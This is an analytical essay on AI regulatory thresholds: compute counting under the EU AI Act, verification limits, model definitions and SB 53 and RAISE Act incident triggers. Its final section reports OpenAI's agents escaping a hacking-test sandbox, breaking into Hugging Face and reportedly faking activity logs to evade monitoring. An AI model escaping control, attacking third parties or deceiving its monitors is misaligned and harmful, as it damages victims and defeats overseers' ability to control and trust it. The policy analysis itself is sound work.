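The study lists the practical questions that the European threshold raises, including which models it should catch and when to update it. It calls these questions "difficult to answer from a purely scientific perspective". This is more cautious than saying that science can't settle them, but the reason given is that the answers also depend on the regulation's goals and on practical constraints. The study finds no clear answer to where the best threshold lies, and says that 10^25 may or may not be reasonable, depending on those goals.

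Speaking for themselves and not the Commission, they recommend that regulators use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 for that purpose. They think the current threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also warn that a threshold set too low could make it harder for research institutions and smaller developers to innovate and reach the market, while one set too high could weaken oversight of systems that might transform society.

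The figure of 10 to 20 comes largely from what a regulator can manage. Capacity matters because a rushed evaluation of 200 models may protect people less than a careful evaluation of 20. But a regulator's capacity depends on its budget, which the legislature sets. Suppose 60 models pass the cut-off probability and the regulator has staff to examine 20. If the remaining 40 each have a 2% chance of being dangerous, the expected number of dangerous models that nobody examines is 0.8. The legislature could fund more evaluators. If it doesn't, it has decided that the money is worth more than the protection, and calling the result a capacity constraint makes that decision harder to see.

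A top-20 rule also takes no account of how dangerous the models are. It covers 20 models even if all of them are harmless, and only 20 even if 100 are dangerous. The paper raises the question of whether the goal is to learn early what is coming or to catch every model with a certain level of capability. The top-20 rule suits the first goal much better.

They suggest that if evaluations consistently find minimal risk, the threshold may be too low. The formula shows why regulators should be slow to draw that conclusion. If each model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, 20 evaluations in a row will find nothing about 82% of the time, and 100 in a row will do so more than a third of the time. Legislators who count a missed danger as 99 times as bad as a needless burden should expect a long series of evaluations that find nothing. With 10 to 20 models to examine each year, they would wait many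 years before the results were informative. If the chance were 10%, 20 clean results in a row would happen only about 12% of the time, so they would be good evidence that the chance was lower.

### When accuracy is "appropriate"

Legislators can't avoid the weighing by replacing the number with an open standard. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as many medical devices, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices that someone has to make before this phrase can be applied: which measure of performance to use, how to balance several measures, what data to test the system on, and what score is good enough.

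The main example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles. Melanoma is rare, so a program that always answers "no melanoma" can be right nearly every time. Suppose 100,000 people use an app and 200 of them have melanoma. The table compares three invented programs.

| | Missed melanomas | False alarms | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 200 | 0 | 99.8% |
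| Program A | 60 | 1,000 | 98.9% |
| Program B | 20 | 5,000 | 95.0% |

The useless program scores highest on ordinary accuracy because that measure counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed melanoma is more than about 7 times as bad as a false alarm, program A is better than the useless one, and if it is more than 100 times as bad, program B is better than A. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss weights of this kind, and add that using any weight assumes a patient's death can be compared with the efficiency of a health service, an assumption some people reject.

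Choosing a passing score involves the same judgement, such as whether the program should match the average dermatologist or the best one. They suggest that software replacing a dermatologist's check-ups should do better than dermatologists, while software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner could do less well. The test data matter too, because melanoma can look different in different populations, and a good overall score may hide poor results for a group that is rare in the data. They doubt that the harmonised technical standards, which European standards bodies are now preparing at the Commission's request, will settle these questions. Providers will therefore make most of the choices, subject to later review by the authorities.

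This comparison partly supports writing numerical thresholds into law. Under Article 15, a company weighs its own costs against its patients' losses in technical documents that few outsiders read. Under Article 51(2), an elected legislature did the weighing, and everybody can see the resulting number even if they can't see the reasons.

### One judgement, made in public

People who defend thresholds on formal grounds can base their reply on that difference. They can concede that legislators make a value judgement when they write the law, since Weber's separation of making rules from applying them doesn't require legislators to be neutral. Once the legislature has made that judgement, officials can apply the rule without asking how bad a missed danger would be.

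Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying AI systems in two steps. First, a public authority sets the acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which the system will operate, a step they call "a normative act". Then technicians run a statistical test to find an upper limit on the system's actual failure rate, and the system passes or fails. They model this on aviation, where a function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion operating hours. An engineer certifying a flight computer doesn't have to consider whether that is the right number.

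The second stage still requires some judgement, because a test on a sample always leaves some doubt. If the authority allows one failure in 1,000 uses, about 3,000 trials without a failure would give 95% confidence that a system meets the limit, and about 4,600 would give 99%. Rudner's question of how much confidence is enough therefore arises again. The authority can answer it in the first stage, when it sets the failure rate, but only if somebody notices the question. The test that Levy and Perl propose also covers only errors that arise within the system, so an authority that relied on the certificate alone would leave out harm from deliberate attacks.

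Compute thresholds are easier to apply than this, apart from disputes about how to count operations. But they raise the problem Jeffrey illustrated with the physician and the veterinarian, because a single verdict has to serve several purposes. The European duties that begin at 10^25 FLOP differ greatly in cost, so the formula gives them different cut-offs. Suppose a needless notification costs a hundredth as much as a needless evaluation, and a notification prevents a tenth as much harm. A legislator who gives a miss 9 times the weight of a needless burden for evaluations should then give it 90 times the weight for notifications. Her cut-off is then 10% for evaluations and about 1% for notifications. On the invented probabilities used above, she should require notifications from roughly 10^25 FLOP and evaluations from 10^26.

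The reply also assumes that the legislature did the weighing in public. Erben and colleagues, writing for the Commission's own science service, say that the EU "likely" set its threshold to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting, so even they were inferring the reason. If their inference is correct, it explains which models legislators had in mind but not why the losses of the people exposed to those models outweighed the costs to their developers.

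## Whether compute thresholds are predictable and provable in practice

The formal case for compute thresholds depends on facts as well as legal theory. It assumes that developers can predict whether a model will cross the threshold and that others can check the answer. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, is a good test case because Meta published the figures needed to calculate its training compute. Many developers of comparable models keep such figures secret.

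### Two ways of counting

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. The hardware method starts from the chips:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*C* is the training compute, *N* the number of chips, *L* the number of seconds they run and *H* each chip's peak speed in operations per second. *U* is utilisation, the average share of peak speed the chips reach, which is usually well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

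The other method starts from the model:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token. It does about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

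Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The second formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure. Meta also reported using 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. At the H100's peak speed, which the Commission puts at 989 trillion operations a second, those hours would amount to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. That is nearly three times Meta's figure, so the hardware estimate depends on utilisation.

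| Method | Assumption | Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6 operations per parameter per token | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Hardware | 20% utilisation | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Hardware | 35% utilisation | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Hardware | 50% utilisation | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Hardware | 60% utilisation | 6.6 × 10^25 |

The two methods give the same result if the chips ran at about 35% of their peak. At 50%, which the Commission assumes in its worked examples, the hardware method gives about 45% more than the other method. But every estimate in the table lies between the European threshold and the American ones, so Meta's choice of method doesn't change the legal result, and a rough count is enough for a model this far from a threshold.

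The methods' estimates can differ much more for small models. To justify its criterion of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, the Commission estimated the compute of eight unnamed models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. One, which it calls Model H, has 1 billion parameters and took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The Commission converts this into 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming 50% utilisation. The token formula would give the same total only if the developer had used about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other model on the list.

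The chip-hours match those that Meta published for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.23 billion parameters and was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. If this is Model H, the token formula gives only about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and the Commission's two methods would put the same model on opposite sides of its threshold. Most likely, the chips ran far below 50% utilization or some of the hours went to other work. Meta could check this in its own records, but an outsider with only the published hours could not.

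The token formula also covers fewer models than it seems to. The Commission offers it for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models now use only some of their parameters for each token, so their developers have to count the parameters in use.

### What developers have to count

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training. Recital 111 includes pre-training (the main training run on a very large body of data), fine-tuning, and generating synthetic data (training material produced by another model). The Commission thinks methods change too fast for a complete list, so it tells providers, as a general rule, to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This is an open standard inside a formal rule, and the Commission narrows it with examples.

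| Counts towards the 10^25 line | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and other tests that don't improve the model |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a "parent" model whose outputs this one learns to imitate |
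| | Experiments that only taught the engineers something |

Under these rules, a developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. This is easy enough to apply, but the third row is harder to defend. A model can inherit abilities from another model by taking over its parameters or by imitating its answers, and the compute that trained the other model counts only in the first case. Some small models therefore get much of their ability from compute that the law does not attribute to them.

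The count for the 10^23 criterion is narrower and includes only compute that directly updates the model's parameters, so one model can have different totals for the two thresholds.

The European Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute whose result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. If a provider estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be 1.04 × 10^25, and the estimate would still be acceptable. Any estimate from about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 is compatible with a true total on either side of the 10^25 threshold. If two models' training compute differed by 2%, with one just under the threshold and the other just over, nobody could say with confidence which had used more.

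A defender of the formal view needn't worry much about this, because the band is narrow compared with the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. A developer that wants to be sure of its status can plan to stay outside the band, or notify the Commission anyway and accept the duties.

The timing also suits developers fairly well. Providers should estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run starts, since they have to reserve chips for it in advance. If the estimate is above the threshold, their two-week period to notify the Commission starts immediately. If it is below, they have to keep monitoring their compute use, and the two weeks start when they know that the model will exceed the threshold.

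This works less well for a model that its developer keeps improving. The Commission treats all work on a model after the large pre-training run, including work after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle, and wants providers to monitor their compute throughout. But recital 111 describes cumulative compute as including compute used to improve a model "prior to deployment". A provider that adds a lot of training to a model after release could reasonably wonder whether it counts.

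The rules for counting compute toward the 10^25 threshold come from the Commission's guidelines, so they have the same weak legal footing as the 10^23 criterion. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, and the Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines.

Sources conflict on whether the Commission has already done so. *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives both 18 July 2026 and 28 April 2026 as the date the Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose AI. At the start of May 2026, the Commission's download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still gave the publication date as 18 July 2025, which counts against an April revision. Mayer Brown's July date is exactly one year after the original, and the firm describes the same 10^23 criterion as the 2025 text.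 In late August 2026, the overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu still described the two-week notice and the 10^25 line. The firm probably got the year wrong, though a minor revision in July 2026 remains possible.

The Commission raised its criterion for general-purpose models from 10^22 FLOP in the consultation that closed on 22 May 2025 to 10^23 in the final guidelines eight weeks later, as Belitz points out in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. A footnote in the guidelines explains that several of the models the Commission had first used as examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, and that it decided these were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The tenfold increase therefore came from a change in which models the Commission considered relevant, not from the discovery of a counting error.

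### Who can check the figure

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers submit their notifications to its AI Office through an online platform. They report their own estimate of their compute to two significant figures and describe how they made it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on self-reported compute. None has an independent technical means of checking that a figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run. The paper uses the revoked executive order as its American example, not the newer state laws. It also rates how ready 20 possible mechanisms are, and the ones that could measure compute directly are far from ready.

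Cloud companies' billing records are the most practical source of evidence on training compute today. They already show which chips a customer used and for how long, which is most of the information needed for the hardware formula. But each company has records only for its own customers, and these don't cover developers that train in their own data centres.

Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. In one set of tests it was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model, but most of its alarms could still be false if training jobs are rare. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag 95 of the training jobs and 495 of the others, so about five out of six alarms will be false. Nobody has tested the software systematically against customers who try to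 disguise their work.

Electricity use is a coarser signal. Training BLOOM, an earlier language model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, while 16,000 H100s drawing their maximum of 700 watts each would use about 270,000 kilowatt-hours a day. A regulator could hardly miss a site of that size, but a climate simulation can have a similar power draw, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring confuses AI training with other computing.

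The H100 chip has counters that track its floating-point operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, so they offer little protection against tampering. A purpose-built meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to become common enough. If the industry started now, regulators could have reliable counts in roughly five and a half to eight years.

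Until then they can look for inconsistencies. The Joint Research Centre study *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests comparing the results of the two counting methods. Meta's figures for parameters, tokens and chip-hours together imply a utilisation of about 35%, which is plausible. If another company's figures implied 3%, the Commission would have good reason to ask how the remaining chip capacity was used. But all the inputs come from the company, which could submit false figures that agree with each other.

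Income tax also depends on people declaring their own figures, but in many countries employers and banks report the same income separately. Cloud companies could similarly report the compute used by developers that rent their chips, but there is no equivalent third party for developers that own their chips.

Under the GPAI guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. The company may not know how much compute the original took. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the guidelines supply fallback thresholds for companies that can't be expected to know or estimate that amount.

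Finding models that nobody declares is harder. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, looks for large models from lesser-known developers by checking results on public tests of ability. If a model scores at least as well as the weakest models known to have taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, Epoch examines it more closely. This method is sensible, but it is awkward for the theory behind the threshold. The law uses compute to estimate capability because capability is hard to measure, and here researchers have to estimate compute from capability.

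Compute can still be proved in a legal dispute. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, and a company that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP leaves plenty of evidence, including chip orders, electricity bills and engineers who remember the run. The JRC study also mentions protection for whistleblowers. Such evidence could probably show that a model was far above the threshold, though it might not settle a case within the 30% margin. But somebody has to suspect the company first, whereas a formal rule was supposed to make checking routine.

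### Whether the number still finds the right models

Even if developers could perfectly predict and prove whether a model crosses a compute threshold, the threshold would still have to cover roughly the right models. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, those are the most advanced models of the day. Epoch knew of one model above it in March 2023, GPT-4, and had counted more than 30 by June 2025.

The number of models above the threshold will almost certainly keep rising. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts a total of between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. That is too many for all of them to be among the most advanced.

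Raising the threshold to 10^26, as the JRC study recommends, would help only temporarily. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above that level, and projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The higher threshold would therefore cover about as many models in early 2027 as the lower one did in mid-2025, so a tenfold increase would delay the growth in the number of covered models by about a year and a half. Growth in training compute gives a similar estimate. Ansari says that compute for the largest systems has doubled about every six months, which means a tenfold rise every 20 months. At that rate, a threshold would have to quadruple every year to keep pace with the most advanced models.

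Epoch counts only notable models, so its projections probably understate the totals, especially for the lower threshold. The projections also assume that recent trends continue, and there has already been at least one exception. In September 2025 Epoch's researchers concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier, yet GPT-5 was generally more capable. They thought OpenAI had gained more from giving a smaller model extra training after the pre-training stage than it would have from a larger pre-training run. They expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

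A threshold set between the amounts of compute used to train these two models would have covered the older, weaker one and exempted its successor. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the US threshold of 10^26 operations falls in that range, because the company has not published a compute figure for either model.

Compute spent when people use a model is a bigger problem. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on one takes, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token. A 1,000-token answer takes about 8 × 10^14 operations. If the model instead makes 100 attempts of 100,000 reasoning tokens each, it uses 10,000 times as much compute and may well solve a harder problem. Neither amount counts towards the total under the AI Act, although the same operations would count if the developer used the answers as private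 training data.

In his paper on compute at the time of use, Ansari finds that the European, American and British regimes do not address it. He describes two other ways capability can grow after training. Developers can connect a modest model to tools, a memory and a program that lets it work through a task in steps, and they can compress a capable model until it runs on an ordinary computer. He concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier.

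The *Training Compute Thresholds* study is more cautious. It says the correlation has weakened, but still considers compute the best available way to estimate a model's potential before release. It admits in a footnote that its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. It adds that, of the companies building the new reasoning models, only the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training. Even researchers studying this proxy for the Commission therefore rely largely on general lessons and informal conversations with companies' employees.

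Ansari would still keep thresholds as a first screen. This seems right, since a developer can usually get more out of a strong model than a weak one by using more compute on its answers. The threshold then identifies models worth examining, but it is much less informative about the models it leaves out.

### A protein model below the line

ESM3, a model that generates proteins, raises a different difficulty because legislators and the Commission had language models in mind when they chose their thresholds. A user can give ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in the rest. According to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* announcement, the company trained the model with more than 10^24 FLOP, which it believed was the most compute ever used on a biological model. That is about a tenth of the compute that triggers the European presumption.

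Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the EU should regulate ESM3. They divide the path to a biological attack into seven steps and judge that a model like ESM3 could make four of them easier. They also point out that recital 110 of the AI Act includes lower barriers to weapons development among systemic risks, and that Annex XIII, which lists criteria for classifying models, mentions biological sequences.

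Compute isn't the only reason ESM3 falls outside the Act's systemic-risk category. It works with proteins, not language or pictures, so it isn't general-purpose under the guidelines, and only general-purpose models can have systemic risk under the Act. Raising or lowering the 10^25 line wouldn't change this. The paper's preferred solution is for the Commission to revise its guidelines and classify ESM3 individually, which the Act allows for models below the line. The paper also considers an amendment that would let the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk even if it isn't general-purpose.

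The argument that biological tools are dangerous is weaker than the argument that the law has a gap. Qureshi and colleagues say their ratings of the seven steps are subjective and have no experimental support. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk, partly because an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory.

They also seem to have made a mistake about compute. They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which anyone can download, but EvolutionaryScale reported its figure of more than 10^24 for the largest version, which has 98 billion. If the company trained both versions on the same number of tokens, the smallest, with a seventieth of the parameters, took only about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the 10^23 criterion. Correcting the mistake strengthens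 their main point, since the version that is easiest to misuse would fall below every European threshold.

Legislators could lower the general threshold until it caught a biological model such as ESM3, but it would then catch a great many weak language models too. Executive Order 14110 instead required reporting from 10^26 operations for most models and from 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. The largest ESM3 model would have been well above the lower threshold. This is still a formal rule, and a developer would rarely be in doubt about which threshold applied. But somebody had to decide that the threshold for biological models should be a thousand times lower, and they could not have derived that ratio from counting operations.

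### Who gets the certainty

The claim that compute thresholds are predictable holds up well for developers. A company planning a training run knows its chips, parameters and tokens, so unless the total is close to the threshold, it can be sure of its legal status before it spends the money, which is most of what Hayek wanted from a fixed rule.

The claim that compute thresholds are provable is weaker, because the company supplies the compute figure. Numerical thresholds were attractive partly because officials would only have to compare two numbers, which would make them hard to lobby. But an official who doubts the company's figure has to ask what the company left out, how busy its chips were and whether a batch of synthetic data was really public, and some of those questions need judgement. Outsiders who worry about a model are worse off, because they usually can't see the figure at all.

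Fit with the aim is the weakest part, and it weakens every year the threshold stays the same. The Commission could restore some of that fit by raising the threshold often, but this would undermine the predictability that the formal view values most. If the threshold quadrupled every year, a developer reserving chips 18 months ahead would have to plan for a threshold about eight times the current one and trust the Commission to raise it on time.

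## Model definitions and incident triggers: how far numbers and deadlines can replace judgement

A compute threshold applies only to the kinds of model the law covers, and a reporting deadline starts only when something happens that the law treats as an incident. Legislators define these models and incidents mostly in words, and in 2026 those definitions did more than any compute threshold to determine what developers had to tell the authorities.

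### What counts as a general-purpose model

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model is an open standard, because deciding whether a model's range of tasks is wide takes judgement. The definition also excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

The European Commission added a number to the definition because many firms have to decide whether it covers them and need conditions that are simple to check. Its guidelines also say that a list of required tasks would be unworkable. Recital 98 of the Act had already suggested that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission preferred training compute because it combines model size and the amount of data in one figure, and it chose 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model of that size.

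The test also requires that the model can generate language, or images or video from text. In the Commission's view, language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, so models that produce it can usually do more kinds of task.

The guidelines apply this test to ten hypothetical models.

| Hypothetical models | Training compute | More than 10^23 FLOP? | Meets the full test? | General-purpose, in the Commission's view? |
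|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| One text model that can't do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No | No | No |
| Two for chess or video games, and for weather or physical systems | 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Six for transcription, speech, sharpening images, repairing images, music and sound effects | 10^24 | Yes | Yes | No |

The number alone gives the wrong answer for eight of the ten models. The condition about output corrects two of these, and the other six require judgement. The Commission chose these examples to illustrate difficult cases, so the test would be right much more often for the models companies sell, most of which resemble the first row.

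The test is hard to apply, even for the Commission, which wrote it. In its guidelines, the Commission treats the ability to generate images as enough for models that sharpen and repair images, although the test requires generating images from text. The model for sound effects can produce speech, but not well enough to sustain a short conversation, so the Commission doesn't count it as general. Somebody would have to decide how good the conversation must be for such a model to count.

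Conversely, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it can, exceptionally, perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission says that a case-by-case assessment "will always be necessary". The threshold can't replace the definition, but it still saves work, because a company with an ordinary language model trained with 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to argue about whether the model is general-purpose.

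California also combines a generality requirement with a compute threshold, but the requirement rarely affects which models are covered, because hardly any specialised model comes near 10^26 operations. ESM3, a protein model, took about a hundredth of that. The law covers a developer as soon as it starts training such a model, and has no exclusion for research. A model still in testing is therefore more clearly covered by Californian law than by European law, which matters when something goes wrong during a test.

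### The meaning of systemic risk

The EU AI Act's duties that begin at 10^25 FLOP are meant for models with systemic risk. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that the Act defines this risk separately from the rule that classifies models. Article 51 seems to make high-impact capabilities enough for a model to qualify. But Article 3(65) requires a significant risk that is specific to those capabilities and can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products other firms build on it. They argue that a model must also meet this definition, because otherwise a very advanced model with near-perfect safeguards would count as systemically risky just for being advanced.

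The Commission's guidelines are stricter about safeguards. Under them, a provider can't avoid the category by pointing to protective measures, because the model still poses the risk and the provider has to keep reducing it.

The harder problem is the word "specific". Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings:

1. The *kind* of risk must be specific to the most advanced models. But older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation, so this reading would exclude many of the risks the Act is about.
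2. The *level* of risk must be specific to them. Helping with cyberattacks then counts if the most advanced models make attacks much more likely or more harmful than older ones do.
3. The risk must come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models have them too. Writing text is one of these, so large-scale discrimination and false information could count.

They would prefer the third reading but conclude that the second fits the Act best. According to Recital 110, systemic risks increase with capabilities, and the guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the top models.

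The second reading has the awkward consequence that a risk can stop being systemic as the danger to the public grows. Suppose older models give a would-be attacker a 1% chance of success and the newest ones give 5%. The difference is large, so the risk is systemic. If the older models improve until they give 4.5%, the risk is no longer specific to the newest ones, so it no longer counts as systemic. Hacker and colleagues describe a related "moving target problem", in which a model loses its classification because better models appear, even if the model and its use haven't changed. They also note that people have used image generators that are far from the most advanced to make sexual pictures of others without consent.

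Their remedy is to define systemic risk by the harm and to specify separately which models the duties apply to. Legislators could then use a compute threshold, a release date or company size, and admit that they chose it to spare small firms, give developers a clear line, or concentrate the regulator's efforts. Defenders of formal rules should welcome this, because it makes clarity a legitimate reason for deciding whom the law covers, though it also removes the suggestion that models below the line are safe.

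### The clock and the trigger

A duty to report has an incident trigger, which is the event or harm that starts the duty, and a clock, which is the time the developer then has to report. The clock is usually a formal rule, while triggers range from almost formal to entirely open to judgement.

| Rule | Trigger | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 3(49) and 55 | A "serious incident": an event that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" |
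| EU Code of Practice, which providers may sign | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" of one of four kinds | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A "critical safety incident", defined much as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours where life is in danger |

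According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Illinois also has a law modelled on California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts New York's 72-hour reporting deadline with the deadlines in California and the EU's Code, which are tiered by severity.

California's reporting deadline is five times as long as New York's. An authority that hears of an attack on day 3 can warn other likely victims much earlier than one that hears on day 15, but a company that reports on day 3 will also make more mistakes. This difference matters only if the law counts the event as an incident, because otherwise neither deadline applies.

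These deadlines also require judgement, because someone must decide when the developer discovered the incident. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report after "discovering the critical safety incident". A company may see strange entries in its logs in May, suspect an attack in June and be sure of it in July. If discovery requires certainty, a company that investigates slowly gets more time to report.

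California's four kinds of critical safety incident stand in the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces:

1. Someone gets at a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters) without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, becomes real and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
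4. A model uses deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

The first and third kinds of trigger are nearly formal, because people can usually agree on whether somebody was hurt, even if they disagree about the cause. But these triggers apply only after an injury. San Francisco Public Press, in its history of the bill, put the final text's treatment of hacked code under the heading "no harm, no need to report". The fourth kind requires no harm, but someone must judge what counts as deception and how much the risk has increased.

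The same statute defines the term differently in its whistleblower protections. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) quotes that definition, which covers theft of model weights even if it causes only property damage and no injury, but doesn't cover deceptive behaviour. So if thieves used stolen weights to rob a bank, the law could protect an employee who reported the theft, while the company might have no duty to report it unless the loss passed a billion dollars.

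### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The second and fourth kinds of incident depend on California's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

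Unlike the number of deaths, the threshold of 10^26 operations is a proxy, and its defenders can say that it merely helps the authorities find the models that matter. When legislators write "more than 50 people", they decide how much loss of life is enough to bring a harm within the law. That isn't a technical choice, even though the figure is as precise as any in the statute.

A legal limit stated as a number of people harmed or a sum of money implies a rate of exchange between the two. An earlier analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly gave the limit as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, which implies $10 million per person. The enacted law lowered the number of people to 50 but kept the $1 billion, which raised the implied value to $20 million. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at about $13 million in its cost-benefit analyses in 2023, so the legislature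 moved from below that figure to above it. It probably didn't calculate any of this, and the comparison is rough, partly because the law counts a serious injury the same as a death.

The definition also determines which losses are added together. An attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property is not catastrophic, because neither limit is passed, whereas one that seriously injures 51 people is. Ten separate incidents with ten deaths each don't count either, since the harm must come from a single incident. According to the later analysis for the California State Assembly, a fall in share value isn't property damage. Exposing the medical records of a million people doesn't count unless somebody can express the harm as damage to property.

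A natural lawyer would say that morality requires some limit here but allows several. That seems right for the choice between 50 and 60 deaths, but it is harder to accept for the choice between 50 and 1, the number used for the first and third kinds of incident. The legislature may have reasoned that a company should report any death from a loss of control but needn't write a safety plan against every risk of one death, which is a sensible moral distinction.

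The number is also less certain when the law applies it to risk, as it does in the fourth kind of incident. Officials can count the dead after an event, but beforehand they have to estimate whether there is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths. A figure that works as a formal rule for past harm therefore becomes an open standard when applied to risk.

### The attack on Hugging Face

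In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step) got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said days later that its models were responsible.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

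This answer takes almost no judgement for the first three kinds of incident. Nobody had stolen OpenAI's model weights and nobody was hurt. The incident was an obvious loss of control, and the definition of catastrophic risk describes this kind of conduct, an attack by agents that no human was directing. But the law required more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and the attack caused neither.

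The fourth kind is less clear. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the text excludes only deception in an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research organisation METR, reports that agents faked parts of their activity logs. If they did so to hide from OpenAI's monitoring, two of the conditions were arguably met, and the remaining question was whether the episode demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

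Reasonable officials could answer that question either way. About 700 agents had joined an attack on another company, which suggests that a later model could do the same to a hospital or a power grid. But the agents were trying to get the answers to their test, and a raid on a software company falls far short of 50 deaths. The Office of Emergency Services may have considered all this and decided that there was no duty to report, but it would have reached that decision by judgement rather than by reading a number.

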